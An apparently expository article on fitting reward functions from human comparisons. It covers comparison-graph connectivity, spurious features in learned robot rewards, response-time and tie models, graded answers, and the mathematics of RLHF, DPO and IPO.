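Suppose that in the commuter's test pairs, one journey is always a unit faster, and it is a unit more comfortable half the time and a unit less comfortable the other half. Connectivity is 1 if the training pairs have the same mixture, 0.2 if the faster journey is more comfortable in 90% of them, and 0 if it is more comfortable in all of them. For any reward that is a weighted sum of features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of feature differences in training, after rescaling by the corresponding matrix for the test.

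For a fixed list of options, with test pairs drawn evenly, the measure is proportional to λ₂, which is zero when the comparison graph is disconnected. Pukdee and colleagues normalise by the variance of f - g in this case, so the measure equals the number of options times λ₂. A more flexible model cannot have higher connectivity than a simpler one contained in it, because its minimum is taken over more functions.

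Their theory bounds a reward model's accuracy using connectivity and the size of the true reward gaps, or *margins*. An estimated gap has the right sign whenever its error is smaller than the true gap. Large gaps therefore make it easier for the model to order two answers correctly, even though each choice between them reveals little about how large the gap is.

In their 16-item simulation, they also varied how they drew the rejected answers but kept the true rewards the same. Connectivity was 3.3 when all rejected answers were equally likely and 4.0 when low-scoring ones were slightly favoured. It fell to 0.03 when the rejected answers were almost always the worst ones, and to 0.006 when they were almost always the best. Low connectivity went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. The measure describes the pair of functions that is hardest to tell apart,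 and the true reward may not be close to either.

Pukdee and colleagues also trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets, using features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then relabelled a set of UltraFeedback pairs with a Skywork reward model and tested all four linear models on those pairs.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
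|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the highest connectivity and did better than the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margins. UltraFeedback had larger margins than SHP and the best accuracy. These results fit the theory, but four datasets are too few to establish it, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because it came from the same source as the test data. By definition, connectivity should be 1 when the training and test distributions match, yet UltraFeedback's was 0.0009. The estimates therefore seem more useful for comparing datasets than for measuring the theoretical ratio.

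### Right predictions from the wrong features

A reward model can also predict choices well by using features that merely accompany what people want. Tien, He and colleagues studied this in three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They used a known true reward to generate 52,326 comparisons for each task, then trained one robot on the fitted reward and another on the true one.

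| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with fitted reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The fitted reward gave the failing robots higher scores than the successful ones, so the training algorithm was not at fault. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The reward model had learned to favour a smaller *signed* distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and goes behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, speed happened to be slightly correlated with reward, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

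Noise in the choices made the problem worse in a way the accuracy figures did not reflect. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Validation accuracy is measured only on the kinds of behaviour in the dataset, and training then pushes the robot towards behaviour outside it.

Unlike non-identification in the strict sense, these failures could be resolved with the right comparisons. No comparison between clips of equal length can detect a constant added to every reward. But the signed and absolute distances disagree about a spoon behind the patient's head, so comparing that with a spoon at the mouth would reveal which distance matters. The existing data already contained some of the evidence. When the researchers removed irrelevant features from the reaching task, accuracy on new comparisons rose slightly and the robot's behaviour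 improved greatly.

A reward model can also fail because its inputs omit a relevant feature. In another version of the feeding task, hiding the food from the reward model cut the success rate from 97% to 4%. A robot trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. The reward model was misspecified because its inputs lacked something the true reward depended on, and more comparisons would not have supplied it.

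*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a test that comes closer to strict non-identification. Each example has four foods from one category and one from another, and the correct choice is the odd one out. If all the training examples have four fruits, "choose the odd one out" and "choose whatever isn't a fruit" give the same answer. More such examples cannot separate the two rules, but one with four vegetables and a fruit would. Reward models trained on one category often did no better than chance (20%) when tested on another. A method that also used unlabelled examples from the new category learned the right rule by looking for a reward that works the same way across categories.

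Other recent methods add information about which features should matter. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) aims for a reward that stays the same when irrelevant features such as length or style change. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to name the qualities that make an answer good, then creates pairs of answers that differ in one of them. It also creates pairs that differ only in other respects and labels them as ties. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with larger gains on safety and reasoning. However, if the language model names the wrong qualities, the reward model will learn the same mistake from the extra pairs.

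*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) instead uses a stated reason for each choice, for example that one robot avoids collisions. Its training method gives more weight to features that match the reason and less to the rest of the scene. Reward accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of the alternatives when the misleading correlations changed, and robots performed up to twice as well on new tasks. A reason can distinguish two rewards that predict the same choice if it is the real reason for the choice.

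## From 2018: what response times, ties and graded answers add

Besides the pick and a stated reason, an analyst can collect how long the user took, whether they wanted to call the options equal, and how much better they thought the winner was. Response time is the easiest of these to record, and it can settle a question that picks alone leave open.

### Which option is better, whatever the noise

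*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) lets the utility difference between two options x and y, V, vary from one occasion to the next. The user picks x when V is positive and y when it is negative, and u(x) - u(y) is the average of V. The noise around this average can have any shape, which can differ between pairs. A majority for x shows that V is usually positive, but its average could still be negative if the less frequent negative values are large enough. Manski had ruled this out by assuming that the noise has a median of zero.

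Their example is a choice between $1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of $20. The user's utility for m dollars is m^α, where α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4 with the user's attitude to risk. The user takes the safe dollar 60% of the time, yet the lottery's average utility is 0.05 higher, because the lottery has a much higher utility than the dollar when α is high. This result depends on giving $1 a utility of 1 on every occasion. If $20 has a utility of 1 instead, every choice stays the same but the safe dollar's average utility is 0.05 higher.

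Response times can help because people usually decide faster when the difference is larger. Let p be the probability of picking x, and let F_x(t) and F_y(t) be the shares of x picks and y picks that the user makes within time t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x has at least as high a utility as y if

p F_x(t) ≥ (1 - p) F_y(t) for every t.

In other words, whatever deadline the analyst sets, the user must have picked x within it at least as often as y. The proof assumes that response time falls as the absolute value of V rises, but the analyst does not need to know how quickly it falls. If a difference of size c takes exactly time t, the x picks within t are the occasions when V is at least c, and the y picks within t are those when V is at most -c. The condition therefore says that P(V ≥ c) is at least P(V ≤ -c) for every positive c. The average of V is

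∫ [P(V ≥ c) - P(V ≤ -c)] dc, from zero to infinity,

so it cannot be negative.

In the lottery example, the fastest picks all go to the lottery, so the condition fails for the safe dollar. It also fails for the lottery, which is picked less often overall, so the analyst draws no conclusion. The test can never overturn a majority, only confirm it. If time instead depends on differences in the second set of units, the fastest picks go to the safe dollar and the condition holds for it. Response times therefore give evidence about which units matter, which picks alone cannot provide.

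If the logistic model holds, the test identifies the better option. Logistic noise is symmetric, and any model with symmetric noise produces data that satisfy the test's condition for the better option, even if independent random variation stretches or shrinks the response times. The test can also help when majority choices form a cycle among three options, since at most two of the three majorities can pass it.

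With stronger assumptions, an analyst can use response times to predict choices that the user has never made. Suppose all pairs share one symmetric noise curve of unknown shape, and the user has compared B with A and C with A, but not C with B. The analyst finds the time by which the user has chosen B over A in half of all trials of that pair. The predicted probability of choosing C over B is the share of C-versus-A trials in which the user chooses C within that time. For the user with utilities 0, 1 and 2, this method gives the correct 73.1% without assuming a logistic curve. The journal version, *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021), reports "remarkable prediction accuracy" when applying these tools.

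### Evidence that builds up to a barrier

Psychologists have a more specific account of timing, the *drift-diffusion model*. While the user thinks, evidence E starts at zero and changes by

E(t) = vt + B(t),

where the drift v is the utility difference and B(t) is a random walk in continuous time with variance t. The user picks the first option when E reaches a barrier at a, and the second when it reaches -a.

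The choice probability follows from the fact that e^(-2vE) has an average of 1 at every moment, because the drift and the randomness exactly offset each other. The average is still 1 when the user decides, so if P is the probability of picking the first option,

P e^(-2av) + (1 - P) e^(2av) = 1, which gives P = 1/(1 + e^(-2av)).

This is the logistic model with a choice precision of 2a. A cautious user, who waits for more evidence, chooses more consistently.

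The quantity E - vt also has a constant average, of zero. At the moment of decision, the average of E is aP - a(1 - P), or a tanh(av), so

mean time = (a/v) tanh(av).

When v is zero, the mean time is a². If we code the picks as 1 and -1, their mean is tanh(av), and therefore

mean choice / mean time = v/a.

The table shows what times add when a is 1.

| Drift v | Probability of the better option | Mean time |
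|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.8808 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.9820 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.9975 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.25 |

Choices alone barely distinguish a drift of 3 from a drift of 4, because they give little information when one option nearly always wins. But the mean response time is a quarter shorter at a drift of 4. If the model is right, about 35 timed choices would usually be enough to tell the two drifts apart, compared with nearly 2,000 untimed ones.

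The ratio identifies v only up to an unknown scale, the barrier a. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* that a logistic fit to the same choices gives the product of a and v, which together with the ratio determines both a and v.

If evidence is equally noisy for both people, response times can distinguish Ana from Ben, the commuters whose choice probabilities were identical although Ben's weights were twice as large and his precision half as high. On a pair where Ana's drift is 1 and Ben's is 2, Ana's barrier is at 1 and Ben's at 0.5, so Ana takes 0.76 units of time on average and Ben 0.19. But if Ben's random walk has twice the standard deviation of Ana's and his barrier is at 2, his choice probabilities and distribution of response times match hers exactly. An analyst can therefore use response times to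 compare the strength of two people's preferences only if the analyst already knows how noisy their thinking is.

### Fitting a utility function to timed picks

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies a program that chooses which pairs to show and must name the user's best option before its time runs out. Utility is a weighted sum of features. For each pair, the program divides the mean choice by the mean response time, and it fits the weights to these ratios by ordinary linear regression.

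In simulations with 50 questions each, the timed method identified the best option more reliably than logistic regression on the picks alone, especially when preferences were strong. Li and colleagues then fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and times, and simulated new answers from the fitted models. Using times again reduced errors. Choosing evenly matched pairs, without using times, did worse than choosing pairs without regard to closeness. People take longer over close pairs, and the program has to estimate which pairs are close. Because the drift-diffusion model generated the answers, these results show how much response times help when that model is true.

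The method needs repeated answers to the same pair, which preference datasets for language models rarely contain. Echenique and colleagues avoid this with a loss that works on single answers. If z is the pick, coded 1 or -1, t is the time and g is the model's prediction for v/a, the loss is

t g²/2 - z g.

For any one pair, the average loss is lowest when g equals the mean choice divided by the mean time. Minimising the loss over many different pairs does the averaging, so the analyst doesn't have to calculate either mean. The ratio is still v/a if the evidence starts at a random point with an average of zero. Psychologists use this extension to explain why mistakes are sometimes faster than correct answers. It makes maximum likelihood intractable but doesn't change the loss function.

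They tested the method on real choices and response times from 100 people, each of whom made about 141 choices between a sum of money now and $10 later. They fitted a separate model to each person's first 100 choices and used it to predict the remaining 40 or so.

| Model | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Drift-diffusion, picks and times | 6.3% |
| Drift-diffusion, picks only (logistic) | 7.5% |
| Race model, picks and times | 12.2% |

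The gain from using response times was about half a choice per person. Response times changed the estimated preferences more noticeably, making almost 90% of people look more patient. The fitted models probably overstated how much response times vary, because about 95% of the observed times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, when only about 80% should under the drift-diffusion model.

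Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, take a different route to data without repeats. They first estimate the mean time for each pair, t̂, and make a rough guess at the reward difference, r₀, for instance from a logistic fit. With a set to 1, the final reward difference r minimises the average of

(z - (t - t̂) r₀ - r t̂)².

Without the loss's middle term, an estimate of the mean time that is 10% too low would make the reward estimate 11% too high. With it, the error in r is the product of the errors in the mean time and the rough guess, divided by t̂. If the rough guess is 20% too low, the same 10% error in the mean time makes the reward estimate only about 2% too high. Statisticians call a loss with this property *Neyman-orthogonal*.

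For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error of a picks-only fit can grow exponentially with the size of the weights, while their method's error grows only polynomially. They also trained neural networks on 2,000 simulated comparisons without giving the method the barrier's location. The next table gives the mean squared error of the fitted rewards and the *regret*, the reward lost by using the fitted function to choose between new options.

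| Barrier | Picks only | Times, simple loss | Times, orthogonal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.1 / 0.298 | 10.3 / 0.254 | 9.3 / 0.254 |
| 1.5 | 18.4 / 0.381 | 12.3 / 0.315 | 9.8 / 0.312 |
| 2.5 | 20.2 / 0.376 | 13.2 / 0.317 | 10.1 / 0.309 |

Using response times improved both the reward estimates and the decisions based on them. The orthogonal loss estimated the rewards more accurately than the simple one, but the resulting decisions were hardly any better. The largest experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a set of about 500,000 comparisons of generated images, and the orthogonal loss did best there too. However, both the picks and the response times were simulated from an existing reward model, so the experiment provides no evidence about how people's response times behave.

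### Reading time, distraction and slow annotators

A recorded time also includes the time spent reading the options and pressing a key. With a = 1 and an extra delay of 0.5, true drifts of 1, 3 and 4 would be estimated as 0.60, 1.20 and 1.33 if the delay were ignored. The order stays the same, which may explain why Li and colleagues found that ignoring the delay hardly affected how well the program identified the best option. In their simulations the delay was constant for each person, but with written answers it grows with length, so a strong preference between two long answers can look weaker than a mild preference between two short ones.

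Sawarni and colleagues argue that a misjudged reading time has only a higher-order effect on their estimate. This seems too optimistic, because the delay enters both the recorded times t and the estimated means t̂, so it cancels in t - t̂ but not in r t̂. The estimate therefore shrinks as in the example. When the delay is small, the shrinkage is roughly proportional to it.

A distracted user takes longer to answer, which makes the decision look more difficult than it was. Li and colleagues accept that this limits their method in crowdsourced work, where attention varies, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable times. Sawarni and colleagues cap very long times. People also differ in speed, which is harmless if the analyst fits a separate model to each person, as Echenique and colleagues did. Sawarni and colleagues, however, assume that all users share one reward function.

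Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, respond to all three problems by using only the order of the times. They group the comparisons by annotator, and can divide them further, for example by the length of the texts. Within each group, they rank the comparisons from fastest to slowest and train the reward model to give faster picks larger reward gaps. For two comparisons, where s₁ is the predicted gap in favour of the chosen answer in the faster one and s₂ the gap in the slower one, the model gives the observed ranking a probability of

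[e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1)] × [e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)].

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero. This comparison is always ranked last, so training pushes both gaps above zero. With a single comparison in the group, the formula becomes σ(s), the Bradley-Terry model. Like Debreu's theorem, the method relies on the order of utility differences, but it takes that order from response times instead of choice frequencies.

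On simulated data in which annotators worked at different speeds, ResponseRank matched a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full dataset while using 61% to 83% of it. Shuffling the response times made ResponseRank notably worse, so much of the gain came from the times themselves.

The results were different with real annotations. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models, with four annotations for each pair. They trained each version of the reward model on 30 random splits of the data and tested it on RewardBench 2. Ranking by response time did poorly. Ranking by whether the annotator called the preference clear or slight raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Ranking by how many of the four annotators agreed raised it by 3.0 points.

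They suspect that response times failed because annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge several separate qualities and write a justification, all of which added to the recorded time. Times from a dataset with a simpler task might work better. Agreement among annotators, which did work, is a choice frequency from a very small sample, so its success supports asking the same question several times more than it supports timing the answers.

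### Ties

Some users would rather say that two options are equally good than pick one. The statistician Roger Davidson (not the Davidson who ran the Stanford wager experiment) extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow this in 1970. He kept Luce's rule that the odds of a win against a loss equal the ratio of the strengths, and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. With strengths π = e^u, this gives

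P(a wins) = π_a / (π_a + π_b + 2ν√(π_a π_b))

P(tie) = 2ν√(π_a π_b) / (π_a + π_b + 2ν√(π_a π_b)).

The parameter ν ≥ 0 controls how readily the user declares a tie. In another model, which Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, the user declares a tie whenever the perceived difference is below a threshold. In the next table, both models are set so that equally good options tie half the time.

| Utility difference | Davidson: win / tie / loss | Rao-Kupper: win / tie / loss |
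|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1 | 39% / 47% / 14% | 48% / 42% / 11% |
| 2 | 53% / 39% / 7% | 71% / 25% / 4% |

An analyst can discard ties and still recover utility differences under Davidson's model, because the log-odds of a win against a loss equal u(a) - u(b). Under the Rao-Kupper model, the same calculation overestimates the differences, giving 1.47 when the true difference is 1. Discarding ties can also lose information. Under Davidson's model with ν = 1, counting them increases the information about the utility difference by about half when that difference is 2, but adds nothing when the options are equal.

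Offering a tie option does not necessarily help. If users who must choose follow a logistic model with the same utilities, a forced choice between options of equal utility carries twice as much information as an answer that may be a tie. The gap is much smaller when the utilities differ by 2. Allowing ties may still be better if users who see no difference fall back on a habit, such as picking the option on the left.

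Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, used both tie models to train language models. Direct preference optimisation needs a winner and a loser in every pair, so developers often discard close pairs. The paper replaced the method's logistic probability with the two models' win and tie probabilities, but still calculated the utility difference from the two answers' log ratios. Training on a win increases this difference, while training on a tie moves it towards zero.

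For translation, the researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 versions of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, they used an earlier round of training to find the closest pairs, about 15% of the data. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary training, with the slightly better answer labelled as the winner, reduced quality and kept the trained model closer to its starting version. The main benefit of using either tie model was that the extra pairs no longer reduced quality, though they still kept the trained model closer to its starting version. The experiments did not test whether ties reported by people carry useful information, because the researchers identified the ties from scores.

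### When grades help and when they add noise

Annotators can also grade how much better one answer is than another, which should give more information than a pick alone. If one person strongly prefers the first answer and another slightly prefers the second, their picks cancel out, but their grades favour the first. Asking whether a single answer is acceptable or good also adds information that comparisons lack.

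Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, prove that grades can nevertheless make a ranking worse. In their model, an answer k runs from -K to K without zero, its sign shows which item the user prefers, and its size shows how strongly. If γ is the utility difference, the probability of answer k is proportional to

exp(φ(sign(k) γ) + ψ(k)).

The increasing function φ controls the direction of the answer, and ψ makes extreme grades more or less common. The paper ranks the items by their average scores and shows that, with enough users, the chance of a ranking error falls faster if the analyst first reduces every grade to 1 or -1. It reports that simulations and comparisons built from MovieLens film ratings support this.

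The result relies on the strong assumption that, once we know which item the user prefers, the size of the grade depends only on ψ and not on γ. A user would then say "much better" equally often whether the true difference is tiny or huge. Only the grade's sign would contain information about utility, so averaging the grade's size as well would add only noise.

Suppose the utility difference is 1, so the better item wins 73.1% of the time, and users say "slightly better" 70% of the time and "much better" 30% of the time, whichever item they prefer. Scoring these answers as 1 and 2, with a minus sign when the user picks the worse item, gives a mean of 0.60 and a variance of 1.54. The number of answers needed is roughly inversely proportional to the squared mean divided by the variance. This ratio is 0.23 for the graded answers and 0.27 for plain picks, so averaging the grades takes about 16%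 more answers to reach the same accuracy.

Now suppose users say "much better" when the difference they perceive, including logistic noise, exceeds 1. The picks don't change, but the ratio for the grades rises to 0.33, and plain picks now take about 22% more answers than grades.

Xu and colleagues support their model with basketball scores, film ratings and GPT-4's ratings of answers, where large differences are always rarer than small ones. This is evidence about ψ, but it does not show that grades are unrelated to utility differences. An analyst with repeated comparisons can check for a relationship by comparing how often people say "much better" on pairs that split 55 to 45 and on pairs that split 95 to 5. If the rates are the same, the grades are only adding noise and the analyst should drop them. If the rate is higher on the lopsided pairs, the grades carry information that the direction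 of a single pick does not.

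## From 2019: reward models for language models

Developers who train a language model on comparisons use the fitted reward function as a target, so errors in it change what the model writes. Annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices leave much more undetermined than the single constant in the A, B, C example. The extra ambiguity does no harm in the usual training method, but it can ruin other uses of the same reward model.

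### How comparisons train a language model

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) set out the procedure that most later work follows. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarise articles. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and a labeller picked the best. Offering four responses instead of two made better use of the time the labeller spent reading the prompt. The researchers asked for choices because they had found that people struggled to give consistent numerical scores.

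The reward model was a copy of the language model with a new last layer that produced a single number. Ziegler and colleagues fitted it with Luce's formula for a choice among four options, which becomes the logistic model when there are two. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses scored highly on

r(x, y) - λ log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)),

where π₀ is the starting model and π the model in training. The second term averages to λ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them. It keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. It also keeps stories coherent, which mattered because the labellers judged only style.

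Models trained on 5,000 human choices per style wrote continuations that people preferred to the original model's more than 85% of the time. For summaries, training on 60,000 choices produced a model that mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labellers liked this, possibly because copying is a quick sign of accuracy. The labels were also noisy. On four-way choices, where chance agreement is 25%, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the hired labellers only 38% to 46% of the time.

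In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. They first trained the model on human-written answers, then fitted a reward model to comparisons, then ran reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches this design. The reward usually arrives once, at the end of a response, while the penalty is spread over its tokens (the word fragments the model produces one at a time).

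Liu and colleagues describe how practice has broadened to include training on labels from AI systems and on rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. A verifiable reward doesn't have to be inferred from choices, but a program can't check many of the qualities people want in an answer. Some newer reward models write a critique before giving a judgment.

### A free constant for every prompt

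Suppose a reward function r fits the comparisons. Choose any number c(x) for each prompt x and define

r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

c(x) cancels from the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so r' gives the same choice probabilities as r. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states this as a proposition and concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

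In the comparison graph, the answers to each prompt form at least one separate piece. Fang and colleagues note that a connected graph needs only one constraint, such as utilities that sum to zero, to identify the utilities. A dataset with 10,000 prompts therefore needs at least 10,000 constraints. Suppose the worse and better answers to a poem request have rewards of 0 and 2, and so do the worse and better answers to a tax question. Changing the tax rewards to 10 and 12 fits the data equally well, but the worse tax answer then scores far above the better poem.

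A neural network still gives every answer a definite score, because it uses the same features for all prompts. Those features may carry information from one prompt to another, but only under the assumption that reward has the network's functional form. Kaufmann and colleagues make the same point about subject areas, such as programming, when annotators compare answers only within each area. They call comparisons of utility across such areas "not grounded".

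Developers usually normalise the scores. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted the same number from every reward so that the human-written answers averaged zero. This sets the overall level of the rewards but does not determine the differences in level between prompts.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

The constants turn out not to matter for training. For a single prompt, the developer wants the policy that maximises

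Σ π(y) r(y) - λ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

Divide by λ and write r(y)/λ as the logarithm of e^(r(y)/λ). The two sums combine into

-Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ)) ].

Now let Z be the sum of π₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ) over all responses, and define

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ) / Z.

The expression then equals log Z minus the KL divergence of π from π*. Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. This proves the formula that Kallus's method started from. Training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and e^(r/λ) as the evidence.

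Adding c to every reward for the prompt multiplies each term by e^(c/λ) and Z by the same amount, so the policy stays the same. Multiplying the rewards does change it. For two responses, the formula becomes

new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap/λ).

| Starting probability of the better response | Reward gap | Probability after training, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 88% |
| 50% | 1 | 73% |
| 50% | 4 | 98% |
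| 10% | 2 | 45% |

If the true gap is 2 but the developer estimates it as 1, the trained model gives the better response 73% of the time instead of 88%. Choice data identify only the product of utility and choice precision, so noisy annotators can cause this error even with unlimited data.

In the formula, λ determines how strongly the annotators' preferences change the model's odds. A reward model fitted with β = 1 measures gaps in log-odds, so e^(reward gap) is the odds with which annotators pick the better response. With λ = 1, training multiplies the model's own odds by the annotators' odds. With λ = 0.5, it multiplies them by the square of the annotators' odds.

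A scale error that is the same for every prompt is easy to correct, because halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling λ. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have a variance of 1, which discards the log-odds scale. In some experiments they also adjusted λ during training until the KL divergence reached a chosen target, so the original scale did not affect the result. Neither step helps when the error varies by subject, as it did when a careful annotator labelled the programming answers and a hurried one the medical answers. If both responses started out equally likely and λ were 1, the better response would appear 88% of the time in programming and 73% in medicine, and no single λ would make these rates equal.

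### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same formula to skip the separate reward model. As in Kallus's derivation, the reward equals λ log(π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) plus λ log Z(x), and the second term cancels when annotators compare two answers to the same prompt. The developer can therefore put the log ratios straight into the logistic model and choose the policy that minimises the average of

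-log σ( λ log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) - λ log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)) ),

where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. This is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). The language model itself acts as the reward model, with an implied reward of λ log(π/π₀).

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent functions give the same choice probabilities and the same best policy. Each equivalence class contains exactly one function that can be written as λ log(π/π₀), the one for which

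Σ π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/λ) = 1 for every prompt.

Only one member can meet this condition, because adding c to the rewards multiplies the sum Z(x) by e^(c/λ), which is 1 only when c is zero. Subtracting λ log Z(x) from any other member gives this one. In the example where the two responses start out equally likely and λ = 1, rewards of 0 and 2 become -1.43 and 0.57, and so do rewards of 10 and 12.

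DPO therefore fixes all the constants with a normalisation that doesn't affect the policy, but the true constants remain unknown. An implied reward above zero means the trained model gives a response more probability than the starting model did. An excellent answer can have an implied reward near zero if the starting model already wrote excellent answers to that prompt.

The constants can make ordinary reinforcement learning harder, even though they don't change its best policy. Rafailov and colleagues point out that without a baseline to subtract, the training updates can vary so much that learning becomes unstable; DPO needs no baseline.

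In the paper's tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries of forum posts over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4's choices agreed with people's about as often as people agreed with each other, so it was a reasonable substitute for a human judge in these tests.

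### When labels are nearly unanimous

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, found a weakness in this approach. If everyone prefers one response, its log-odds are infinite, and so is the implied reward gap. Dividing that gap by the penalty strength λ leaves it infinite, so the best policy never produces the other response, however strong the penalty.

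An option that wins every comparison has no finite utility estimate, and this happens easily in small samples. If 80% of people would prefer one response to another, three labels will all favour it about half the time. With one label per pair, which is typical of preference data, every observed share is either 0% or 100%. The estimated utility gaps then stay finite only because the network can't fit every label separately or because the developer stops training early.

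In principle the objection also applies to a separate reward model, because both methods have the same best policy whenever the fit has a finite solution. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models do better in practice because developers regularise them, which keeps their rewards finite and so lets the KL penalty hold the policy near the reference model. DPO loses this protection when it drops the reward model.

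Their alternative, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the choice probability itself. A response's reward becomes its probability of beating a random response from the model that generated the data. This can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect. The training loss for each comparison is

(h - 1/(2λ))²,

where h is the chosen response's log ratio, log(π/π₀), minus the rejected response's. Training pushes this difference towards 1/(2λ), whereas DPO goes on increasing it for as long as the labels agree.

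The next table shows the best policy for two responses when the reference policy gives them equal probability. λ is 5 for DPO and 0.5 for IPO, chosen so that the methods nearly agree when 99% of annotators prefer the better response.

| Share of annotators who prefer it | Its probability under DPO | Its probability under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 55.5% | 62.2% |
| 99% | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| 99.99% | 86.3% | 73.1% |
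| 100% | 100% | 73.1% |

Under DPO, an increase in preference probability from 99% to 99.99% matters almost as much as one from 75% to 99%, though the smaller increase may reflect only a few mistaken clicks. IPO avoids this problem by dropping the goal of recovering a utility function. It therefore doesn't need the logistic model to be true, but its rewards depend on which other responses the data happened to include.

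Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested both methods on problems with three or four possible actions and no language model. With three actions and one label for each pair, DPO learned to always choose the undefeated action, whatever the value of λ. IPO stayed close to the starting policy when λ was large. They also note that IPO needs comparisons that cover every action. If one of three actions never appears in the data, the loss fixes only the ratio between the other two actions' probabilities, and the third probability can take any value.

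Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, survey more than 50 papers and describe DPO as simple but prone to overfitting. They cite a proof that methods trained on a fixed set of comparisons, including DPO and IPO, need data that cover the responses of every possible policy. Reinforcement learning that generates new responses during training needs coverage of only the best policy's responses. They use this difference to explain why PPO has outperformed DPO in experiments where the preference data lacked variety. One remedy is to alternate between DPO and collecting new comparisons of the current model's responses. This evidence supports the worry about DPO's weak regularisation, but it gives less support to IPO as the cure, since IPO has the same coverage problem.

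### What each use of a reward model needs

How much of the reward function a developer needs to know depends on what they do with it.

| Use | What must be identified | Do comparisons within prompts identify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses to a prompt | Their order | Yes |
| KL-penalised training with a fixed λ | Reward gaps within each prompt, including their scale | Only if choice precision is known |
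| KL-penalised training with a fixed KL target | The same gaps, up to one common multiple | If choice precision is the same for every prompt |
| Filtering by a threshold across prompts | Each response's level on a shared scale | No |
| Averaging one model's rewards over prompts | The same levels | No |
| Comparing two models' average rewards on the same prompts | Reward gaps within each prompt, on a shared scale | If choice precision is the same for every prompt |

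The answers in the last column assume a logistic link and enough comparisons to link each prompt's responses to one another. Training without a known link function needs further conditions.

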